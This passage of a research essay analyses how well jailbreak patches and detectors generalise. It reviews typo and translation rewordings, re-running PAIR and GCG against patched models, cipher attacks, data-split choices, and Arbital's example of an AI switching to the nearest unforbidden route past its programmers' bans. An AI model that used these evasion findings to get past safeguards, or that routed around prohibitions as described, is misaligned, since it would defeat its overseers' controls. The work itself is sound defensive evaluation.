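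The November safeguard has a T of 0.85 for the original jailbreaks. If the altered prompts would have worked as well as the originals in March, the estimated T is only 0.43 for versions with typos in 5% of their words and 0.50 for versions translated into Chinese and back. Nobody tested the altered prompts on the March version, so the true values could be lower if typos and bad translations weakened the jailbreaks. That might also explain why the average success rate dropped again when 10% of the words had typos.

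The average reworded jailbreak prompt worked no better than asking the forbidden question directly. The November version answered 41.6% of the questions, which covered subjects such as political lobbying and legal advice, without any jailbreak. No kind of rewording got the average prompt above 38.8%. Rewording may simply have hidden the jailbreak from the safeguard, so that the model treated the question roughly as it would have treated a plain one. Only the best prompts did much better than asking directly.

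An attacker would also need several tries. Beating a prompt's original success rate took seven to ten rewordings on average, and two to four for the most effective prompts. If the table's rates are only for rewordings that beat the original rate, they overstate what a single rewording achieves.

Even so, the test is good evidence that a patch for one jailbreak won't necessarily stop another with similar wording. The safeguard stopped many jailbreaks that Shen and colleagues had placed in different communities, but missed prompts that differed from blocked ones by a few typos.

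### Leaving out whole strategies

*AttentionSwitch* (Obidov, Yu and colleagues, 2026) provides the most informative test of unseen strategies. Its patch leaves the model's weights unchanged and adjusts a fifth of the attention heads, which carry information from one token to another. While the model processes a prompt, the patch multiplies the output of each selected head by a number that depends on the prompt. Training chooses the heads and the rule for calculating the numbers so that the model refuses harmful prompts and answers harmless ones as before.

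In their main experiment, Obidov and colleagues used 15 harmful training prompts, five each from plain requests, jailbreaks written by people, and GCG. They tested the patch on these three types and six others, with 235 prompts of each type. The average share of harmful prompts rejected across five open models rose from 71.2% to 96.6%.

Five of the six attacks (PEZ, UAT, AutoPrompt, GBDA and GCG-M) are closely related to GCG, so this result does not show transfer to six new families. All five search for strings in a similar way to GCG, and GCG-M is a version of it. Only PAIR's technique is clearly different from the attacks in the training data.

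Some of the six attacks also barely worked before the patch. On Llama-3.1-8B, UAT succeeded on 2.6% of requests, while asking plainly succeeded on 5.5%, so stopping UAT is weak evidence that the patch generalizes.

In a more useful experiment, Obidov and colleagues trained separate patches on 15 plain harmful requests, 15 human-written jailbreaks or 15 GCG prompts. Treating every prompt that the model didn't reject as a success, their results give these values of T for the two models that were weakest before patching:

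| Model | Training examples | T to human-written | T to GCG | T to PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-7B | Plain requests | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| DeepSeek-7B | Human-written | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek-7B | GCG | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.73 |
| OpenChat-3.5 | Plain requests | 0.71 | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| OpenChat-3.5 | Human-written | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| OpenChat-3.5 | GCG | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.82 |

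In all five models, training on human-written jailbreaks protected against GCG better than training on GCG protected against human-written jailbreaks (0.91 versus 0.82 for DeepSeek). One possible reason is that a GCG prompt is a plain request followed by an odd string, so training on it may teach the model little more than training on plain requests does. Pu and colleagues also found that transfer depends on where the training examples come from. Their defence helped more against other attacks when it used operations taken from the attacks ReNeLLM and CodeAttack than when it used those from PAIR and FlipAttack.

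The rows for plain requests are the most important, because those patches had no jailbreaks in their training data. They still stopped at least 71% of the successes in every column. On DeepSeek, the plain-request patch did at least as well against human-written jailbreaks (T = 0.88) as the GCG patch (T = 0.82), so the GCG result doesn't show that GCG and human-written jailbreaks are close. The two patches differ by only eight prompts out of 235, which could be chance.

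A high T between two jailbreaks is therefore not enough to make them variants. The patch may simply have made the model better at refusing harmful requests in any form. To correct for this, one can subtract the transfer from plain requests:

excess transfer = T(A → B) − T(plain requests → B).

On DeepSeek, the excess from human-written jailbreaks is 0.22 to PAIR and 0.08 to GCG. The excess from GCG to human-written jailbreaks is −0.06. By this measure, PAIR is close to the human-written jailbreaks and GCG is not. This matches how the prompts look, since PAIR also writes readable text. On OpenChat the pattern is similar but weaker, with an excess of 0.07 to PAIR and −0.05 to GCG.

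With these patches, the five models still answered 97% to 98.5% of ordinary harmless requests. They refused 10% to 11% of harmless questions that sound dangerous, up from 8.6% before.

Other patches trained on the same data had very different results. In the main experiment, T to AutoPrompt on DeepSeek was 0.89 for AttentionSwitch, 0.93 for DDPO (which adds a learned vector at one layer) and −0.05 for ASGuard. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 0.96, but the model then gave helpful answers to only 13.6% of harmless requests. The comparison may be unfair to ASGuard. Park and colleagues designed it to repair one known weakness, but a competing team ran it here on a mixture of attacks.

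Other recent defences also need no jailbreak examples. *Steering Beyond the Support* (2026) takes a model's activations for requests it refuses and shifts them in various directions to simulate the internal states of a jailbroken model. It then trains a correction that moves such states back towards refusal. Across three models and six established jailbreak families, success rates were mostly below 5%. This is further evidence that a defence can stop several families without learning what distinguishes them.

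Filters have had mixed results on kinds of attack absent from their training data. On two such kinds, Piet and colleagues' Active Monitoring caught four times as many prompts as their continually retrained detector. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) tested a filter for attempts to extract an application's hidden instructions. With each of four attack families left out of training in turn, the filter caught 99.98% of the attacks on average.

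### Running the attack again

Most of these tests reuse prompts that somebody created before the patch existed. An attacker with a program like GCG or PAIR can instead run it again on the patched model. Obidov and colleagues did this with patches trained on 15 plain harmful requests. These are the success rates for three of their models:

| Model and attack | Before the patch | Old prompts, after | New prompts, after | T, old prompts | T, new prompts |
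|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, PAIR | 28.5% | 1.7% | 21.7% | 0.94 | 0.24 |
| DeepSeek-7B, GCG | 41.7% | 7.2% | 28.5% | 0.83 | 0.32 |
| DeepSeek-7B, PAIR | 62.1% | 15.3% | 27.7% | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| OpenChat-3.5, GCG | 64.7% | 5.5% | 12.3% | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| OpenChat-3.5, PAIR | 69.8% | 10.6% | 24.7% | 0.85 | 0.65 |

The new prompts did better than the old ones in nine of the ten tested combinations of model and attack. On Llama, the patch stopped nearly all the old PAIR prompts, but PAIR regained about three-quarters of its original success when it could revise its prompts against the patched model.

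The new prompts use the same technique as the old ones, so they would count as variants in a taxonomy. But T drops from 0.94 to 0.24 for PAIR on Llama, because the search can keep whatever gets past the patch. RapidResponseBench doesn't test for this, since its variants follow recipes that the researchers fixed in advance. So even when T is high on a fixed set of prompts, attackers may be able to keep using the technique just by running the same program again.

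## How does the definition of a family change the measured result?

A filter's score depends on which attacks count as new. The following example uses invented figures. Suppose a developer trains a filter once, never updates it, and tests it on 100 attack prompts:

| Kind of attack | Prompts | Caught |
|---|---|---|
| Known template, new payload | 70 | 99% |
| New template, known technique | 20 | 90% |
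| New technique, related to a known one | 8 | 60% |
| New cause of failure | 2 | 20% |

Overall, the filter catches

(70 × 0.99 + 20 × 0.90 + 8 × 0.60 + 2 × 0.20) / 100 = 92.5%.

The filter's measured catch rate on new attacks depends on what counts as new. If a new template is enough, 30 prompts qualify and the filter catches 77.3% of them. If only a new technique counts, ten qualify and it catches 52%. If the attack must exploit a new cause of failure, two qualify and it catches 20%.

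The overall score also depends on the mix of prompts. With 40, 30, 20 and 10 prompts in the four groups, the same filter would score 80.6%. A stricter definition leaves fewer prompts to test. A real test on two prompts could only produce a result of 0%, 50% or 100%, not 20%.

In practice, researchers choose a definition when they divide their data into a training set and a test set:

| Division | A test prompt is new if |
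|---|---|
| At random | its exact text is not in the training data |
| By type | no training prompt has its technique label |
| By source | no training prompt comes from its dataset |
| By date | it appeared after the training period |
| By attack program | no training prompt comes from the same program |

### Random splits and held-out types

*Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) includes a typical random split. It shuffles prompts from nine sources, uses 70% for training, and compares hashes (short codes calculated from each text) to check that no text appears in more than one set. Changing a single letter changes the hash, so the same template can still appear in training with one payload and in the test set with another.

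*Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* (Hawkins, Pramar and colleagues, 2025) compared a random split of the data with a split by jailbreak type. The data included the 1,405 jailbreaks and 13,735 ordinary prompts that Shen and colleagues collected, plus the 78 jailbreaks from *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering*. The best detector, a fine-tuned version of the small language model BERT, missed an average of 1.7% of jailbreaks over 30 random splits.

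They then removed all the jailbreaks of one type from the training data and tested the detector on those:

| Type left out | Broader group | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Superior model | Privilege escalation | 0% |
| Sudo mode | Privilege escalation | 0% |
| Simulated jailbreaking | Privilege escalation | 4% |
| Character role play | Pretending | 4% |
| Ethical appeal | Ethical appeal | 8% |

Hawkins and colleagues attribute the good results for the first three types to their similarity to each other. When one was left out, the other two stayed in the training data. Their list of types describes "superior model" and "simulated jailbreaking" the same way, as telling the model to behave as a superior model. The detector did better on two of these supposedly unseen types than on the random split. Leaving out all three together would be a harder test, but they don't report one.

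The detector missed ethical appeals most often. These prompts give the model a moral argument for breaking its rules. Hawkins and colleagues consider them the most distinct type and conclude that more distinct strategies are harder to detect. That is plausible, but five types are too few to establish it. The paper doesn't give the number of prompts in each test, so 8% could be only two prompts out of 25. The amount of training data also varied, because leaving out role play, the most common type, removed the most examples.

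The labels are another weak point. Hawkins and colleagues trained a classifier for each type on a small labelled set and used these classifiers to label the remaining jailbreaks. They report an accuracy above 80% for every label, but this is weak evidence that the classifiers can recognize a rare type. The labelled set has 112 examples of role play but only ten ethical appeals, so a classifier that never chose "ethical appeal" would still be correct on more than 90% of the set. Any ethical appeals the classifiers missed would have stayed in the training data, making the test easier than it looks.

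There may have been even fewer original examples. To make the detector more robust, Hawkins and colleagues created altered copies of prompts by translating them into Spanish and back and then replacing words with synonyms. Every count in their list of types is even, which may mean that the counts include one altered copy of each prompt. If so, the set had only five original ethical appeals. Hawkins and colleagues don't say whether they made the copies before the random splits. If they did, a prompt could be in the training set while its copy was in the test set.

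### Leaving out a whole dataset

All the jailbreaks in that study came from two collections, so it did not test the detector on a new source. Fomin (2026) tested this in *When Benchmarks Lie* with 18 datasets containing 105,000 prompts, including jailbreaks, prompt injections, plain harmful requests and harmless text. The detectors were linear probes on the activations of open models.

The main measure was AUC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen attack a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless prompt. When training and test prompts came from the same datasets, the probe on Llama-3.1-8B had an AUC of 0.996. When Fomin left one dataset at a time out of training and tested the probe on it, the AUC fell to 0.912. The share of pairs in which the harmless prompt scored higher therefore rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. Across four models, the AUC fell by 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points.

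Part of the explanation is that six of the datasets contain only attacks and five contain only harmless prompts. A probe that recognizes one of these datasets by its style can label its prompts correctly without recognizing an attack. A separate classifier identified the source of 96.6% of prompts from the model's internal features, so the datasets are easy to recognize. But this shortcut can't explain the whole gap, because accuracy was still 12.5 points lower when a dataset containing both kinds of prompt was left out of training. That figure excludes one mixed dataset that is 95% attacks.

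Averages also hide large differences between datasets. Leaving the safeguard dataset out of training reduced accuracy on it from 97.9% to 96.7%, while leaving out jayavibhav reduced accuracy on that dataset from 94.5% to 69.1%. AdvBench and HarmBench are both collections of harmful requests. When each was left out of training while the other stayed in, the probe caught 90.8% of AdvBench but only 42.8% of HarmBench.

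Researchers still have to decide which datasets count as separate sources. Fomin merged a small dataset, Gandalf, into a larger one, Mosscap, because both use the same instructions for protecting a password. Treating them as separate would have left close relatives of the Gandalf prompts in the training data. Fomin acknowledges that if two datasets share a methodology, leaving only one of them out of training understates how much worse a detector will perform in use.

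Splitting data by source can also change the kind of prompt between training and testing. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* uses four sources for training and five others for testing in its second split. The training sources include InTheWild, a collection of jailbreaks, and the test sources include AdvBench, whose requests have no jailbreak template. A detector that learned to recognize templates could fail this test even if it would work well on jailbreaks from a new source.

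Many papers define families by the program that produced the attack. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* does this and reports nearly perfect results on unseen families. Three of its four families each come from a named attack program, and the fourth contains the attacks from one earlier paper. All four try to extract an application's hidden instructions, so prompts from different families may well ask for the same thing in similar words.

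*Beyond AUROC* (2026) shows how little variety such a family can contain. Its twelve families include SAA, which adds a string to the end of a prompt. In the published SAA data, every prompt contains the same harmful request, and mainly the string varies. A detector could therefore score well by recognizing one request. The paper replaces this data with 850 different requests, each in the published SAA template with one of the published strings. It also tests these requests without the strings, which helps show how much of the detector's response depends on the attack and how much on the request.

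### Slow drift and 76 templates

Splitting by date avoids the need for labels. This is how Piet and colleagues found that a fixed detector's miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over nine months. They compared it with detectors that they retrained every week, either on labels from people or on the detector's own guesses. These are the shares of jailbreaks caught over the whole period:

| Training | At 1% false alarms | At 0.1% false alarms |
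|---|---|---|
| First month only | 98.0% | 95.8% |
| Weekly, human labels | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Weekly, own labels | 99.8% | 99.7% |

Piet and colleagues conclude that jailbreaks meant to work with any payload change slowly enough for a detector to keep up without human help. But of the about 3,900 jailbreaks in their data, 3,000 are copies of only 76 templates from JailbreakChat, an average of 39 prompts per template.

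To create these 3,000 prompts, they drew ten templates a day from archived copies of the website. On average, half the draws represented novice users, who pick a template in proportion to its votes (upvotes minus downvotes). The other half represented experienced users, who pick a template in proportion to how fast its votes are rising. They then gave each prompt a different harmful payload.

The 76 templates appeared over ten months, or fewer than two new ones a week, compared with 70 prompts a week. In most weeks, the great majority of these prompts probably used templates already in the detector's training data, so they belong in the first row of the invented example. A detector retrained weekly has to recognize a new template only once or twice before that template enters the training data and later copies become easy to detect.

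Counting prompts and counting templates can give very different miss rates. Suppose a detector misses ten rare templates out of 76, and those ten supply 1% of the prompts. Its miss rate is 1% by prompt and 13% by template. If it instead misses one popular template that supplies 6% of the prompts, its miss rate is 6% by prompt and 1.3% by template. So the fixed detector's miss rate of 5.5% in the last month could be due largely to one newly popular template. Piet and colleagues show that individual templates came to dominate the daily samples.

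Counting prompts makes sense for a company that wants to know how much of its traffic a detector will miss, because people copy popular jailbreaks. But it doesn't show how quickly attackers invent new ones. To measure that, one could count each template once, in the week it first appears, and check whether the previous week's detector catches it.

The dates are also approximate. A template enters the dataset on its "peak day", when it received the most votes, even if it had been online for weeks. If a variant's votes peaked before those of the original, the variant enters first.

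Self-training also needed enough human labels at the start. When the first human labels covered one week instead of a month, the weekly self-trained detector caught 97.5% of jailbreaks at a 1% false-alarm rate, slightly fewer than the detector without retraining (98.0%). With human labels every week, starting with only one week of labels made no difference.

### Relabelling the older data

The other 900 or so jailbreaks came mainly from JailbreakHub, which Shen and colleagues assembled for *Do Anything Now*. Piet and colleagues found its labels unsuitable for training a detector. They started with 3,219 prompts marked as jailbreaks, more than twice the 1,405 that Shen and colleagues reported, so the two teams evidently counted differently. They then removed duplicates by source and time, which left 2,674.

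They then excluded 1,036 prompts, all from the website FlowGPT, that were mostly long role-play stories written to get explicit content. These can't be combined with an arbitrary payload. Next, they searched for phrases typical of reusable jailbreaks, such as "if you have understood", and confirmed 223 of the 318 prompts they found. Sorting the remaining 1,320 by hand produced another 643 templates and 72 jailbreaks that already had a payload. (These add up to 938, although the paper gives the total as 900.)

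Only about a third of the 2,674 prompts remained after filtering. Piet and colleagues note that Shen and colleagues didn't design the dataset for detection, and excluding single-use prompts follows from Piet and colleagues' own definition of a jailbreak. But the exclusion probably also makes the data more uniform. Two stories written for different scenes may have little in common, whereas reusable templates tend to share stock phrases, and the researchers found 223 of the templates by such a phrase. They acknowledge that single-use attacks may drift differently.

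Hawkins and colleagues used all 1,405 of Shen and colleagues' jailbreaks without this filtering. Their miss rates therefore differ from Piet and colleagues' in what counts as a jailbreak, as well as in what counts as new.

### Recognizing a jailbreak by its effect

Piet and colleagues' Active Monitoring system tries a suspicious template on other harmful requests, so it doesn't need a family of known jailbreaks. It considers only prompts whose responses OpenAI's moderation filter flags as harmful. GPT-4o-mini extracts the template, which it does correctly 95% of the time. The system then tests the template on Mistral-7B with ten requests, each about a different type of harm.

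The score is the number of different types of harm in the ten responses, and a template that scores five or more counts as a jailbreak. Counting types matters because a model sometimes ignores the new request and answers the original one. All ten responses would then be harmful but of the same type, so the score would be one.

At a 1% false-alarm rate, the system caught 95.9% of the jailbreaks that had produced a harmful response, but 81.5% when failed attempts are included. Piet and colleagues argue that missing a failed attempt does little damage. The first figure fits that view, but it counts only jailbreaks that worked on the model the system uses, as judged by one moderation filter. It would leave out a jailbreak that works only on a stronger model.

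They also tested both of their detectors on two attack programs absent from the data:

| Attack | Active Monitoring | Weekly retrained detector |
|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN | 51% | 10% |
| GCG | 79% | 14% |

The figures cover only prompts that produced harmful responses. The retrained detector caught 99.7% of jailbreaks when the split was by date, but 10% and 14% when "new" meant a different attack program. These real results show the same effect as the invented example, with a larger difference. The tests on the attack programs have few independent cases, because the 1,600 AutoDAN prompts combine 32 attack strings with 50 payloads, and the 1,200 GCG prompts combine 24 strings with 50 payloads.

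### How many variants does an attack have?

Researchers who measure attacks instead of defences face a similar choice, because many attacks have settings, and each combination of settings is a variant. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (May 2026) gives two statistics that summarize a set of variants. The Variant Sensitivity Measure (VSM) is (best ASR − mean ASR) / best ASR, and Union Coverage (UC) is the share of requests on which at least one variant succeeds.

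Suppose one attack has a best ASR of 80% and a VSM of 0.8, and another has a best ASR of 50% and a VSM of 0.2. Their mean ASRs are 16% and 40%, so the attack with the lower best ASR is stronger on average.

One objection is that the best ASR is the right figure to report, since attackers will use whatever works best. The paper's reply is that variants can succeed on different requests. Its tests of PAIR illustrate this. They used 100 requests, three sets of instructions for the attacking model, and one to three rounds of revision. On Mistral-7B, the success rates were:

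| Instructions | One round | Two rounds | Three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role play | 19% | 42% | 53% |
| Logical appeal | 17% | 31% | 55% |
| Authority endorsement | 24% | 47% | 69% |
| At least one of the three | 48% | 75% | 88% |

After three rounds, the best set of instructions, authority endorsement, succeeded on 69 requests, but the three sets together succeeded on 88. A developer who tested only authority endorsement would miss 19 vulnerable requests.

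The paper calculates VSM over all nine combinations, which gives 0.425. But an attacker who can run three rounds has little reason to stop after one. If only the three-round attacks count as variants, the mean rises from 39.7% to 59% and VSM falls to 0.145. The same results then make the attack look fairly insensitive to its settings.

The choice of variants matters even more in the paper's second case, bijection learning. This attack teaches the model a substitution code through examples, then sends the request in that code. The tests combined six codes with six different numbers of examples. The codes differ in how many letters they leave unchanged. By the paper's definition, one code leaves all 26 unchanged, so it's debatable whether it belongs to a family of encoding attacks.

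Most of the successes come from this code. Removing its six combinations leaves 30 variants, and recalculating the statistics from the published results gives:

| Model | Best ASR, all 36 | VSM, all 36 | UC, all 36 | Best ASR, 30 | VSM, 30 | UC, 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 52% | 0.86 | 85% | 4% | 0.85 | 12% |
| Mistral-7B | 81% | 0.80 | 100% | 28% | 0.79 | At least 42% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17% | 0.84 | 43% | 8% | 0.85 | 16% |

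VSM hardly changes, because the best and mean rates fall together. Someone who saw only VSM wouldn't notice that the attack had lost most of its strength. UC falls a great deal, from 85% to 12% for Qwen.

Both statistics also depend on how many variants the researchers try. Adding variants that never work increases VSM by lowering the mean. UC never falls as variants are added, and some of any rise may be luck. If a model's answers vary at random and each attempt has a 10% chance of success, 36 attempts with the same settings would succeed at least once on about 98% of requests. To find out how much the variants themselves contribute, researchers could run the best variant 36 times and compare its coverage with that of 36 different variants.

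### How many families does a study cover?

A study that tests many jailbreaks may cover few families. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses 28 jailbreaks to measure how much performance models lose when jailbroken. Nineteen of the jailbreaks rely on ciphers, and the other nine use techniques such as role play, prompt injection and strings found by a search program.

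One way to adjust for this imbalance is to calculate an effective number of families, using a formula that ecologists apply to species:

effective number = N² / (n₁² + n₂² + …),

where N is the number of jailbreaks and n₁, n₂ and so on are the sizes of the families. If all the families are the same size, the result is simply the number of families. If one is much larger than the rest, the result is closer to one.

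Suppose the 19 ciphers are one family and the other nine jailbreaks are all distinct. There are then ten families, but the effective number is 28² / (19² + 9 × 1²) = 784/370, or about 2.1. Other groupings give different answers. Zhu and colleagues list one or more mechanisms for each jailbreak, such as encoding, persona manipulation or many-shot prompting, which allows two further calculations:

| Family | Number | Effective number |
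|---|---|---|
| All ciphers together, the rest separate | 10 | 2.1 |
| Same first-listed mechanism | 3 | 1.9 |
| Same combination of mechanisms | 12 | 8.3 |
| Every jailbreak separate | 28 | 28 |

The study therefore covers between about two and 28 families, depending on the definition. Under the third row's definition, a cipher combined with a persona belongs to a different family from a cipher alone, which makes sense if combinations fail for different reasons than their parts do. The first row's definition makes more sense if a developer expects one patch to stop all ciphers.

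Averages over the 28 jailbreaks are affected too. A filter that blocked every cipher and nothing else would stop 68% of the jailbreaks but only one of the ten families in the first row. Anyone reporting an average could give both figures, or average within each family first.

The twelve families in *Beyond AUROC* can likewise be merged into fewer. Three use the same method of persuasive paraphrasing with different language models, two (PAIR and TAP) have a language model refine the prompt, and another two add a string to it. Merging each of these groups leaves eight families, with an effective number of 6.5 if each of the original twelve has equal weight. Shen and colleagues' 131 communities must also have an effective number below 131, because their sizes are very unequal.

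### Can the nearest-strategy prediction fail?

The prediction that a blocked attack will be replaced by its nearest unblocked neighbour also depends on how distance is measured. Neither Arbital nor *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* specifies a measure.

In Arbital's example, each step is short on some measure, but no single measure makes all of them short. When the AI switches from heroin to cocaine, it changes the drug and keeps the method. Later, when its programmers forbid it to administer drugs, it keeps the heroin and considers building another machine to administer it, then paying people to do so. Finally, it considers altering people's brains to produce their own opiates, which has a similar effect without any drug.

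Another of Arbital's examples shows how much two measures of distance can differ. A poor chess program keeps moving its queen to the right edge of the board for some strange reason. When its programmers forbid this, it starts moving the queen to the left edge for the same reason. The two behaviours are nearly identical when compared by the reason behind them, but as far apart as possible when compared by the number of squares between the two edges.

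Someone who chooses the distance measure after seeing a new jailbreak can count very different jailbreaks as confirmation that new ones resemble old ones. Suppose a developer blocks a template that casts the model as a ship's cook, and a new jailbreak then succeeds. If it replaces the cook with a hotel chef, it's close in technique. If it keeps the ship's cook but encodes the question, it's close in wording. If it tells the model to open with an agreeable phrase, it exploits the same cause of failure as the persona.

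The more distance measures there are to choose from, the more likely it is that a randomly chosen jailbreak will look close to a blocked one on at least one of them. Suppose an attacker picks the next jailbreak at random from 100 that still work. On any single measure, it has a 10% chance of being among the ten nearest to the blocked one. With seven independent measures, the chance that it is among the ten nearest on at least one is 1 − 0.9⁷, or 52%. Real measures overlap, so the true figure would be lower, but still above 10%.

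To test the prediction fairly, researchers could choose one measure before a patch and use it to rank the jailbreaks that still work afterwards, from nearest to furthest. When attackers adopt a new jailbreak, the researchers would record its rank. A patch that generalizes well blocks all the close variants, so even the nearest remaining jailbreak may be quite far away. With a fixed cut-off instead of ranks, that distance would count against the prediction even if attackers had chosen the nearest jailbreak available.

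If attackers chose at random, about two of 20 successors would fall in the nearest tenth of their lists, and the chance of six or more would be about 1%. Six or more would therefore be good evidence for the prediction on that measure. If the ranks were spread evenly over the lists, the prediction would have failed. JAILBREAKSOVERTIME has some of the data for this test, including dates and votes for 76 templates, but it doesn't record when developers patched their models or which templates they blocked.
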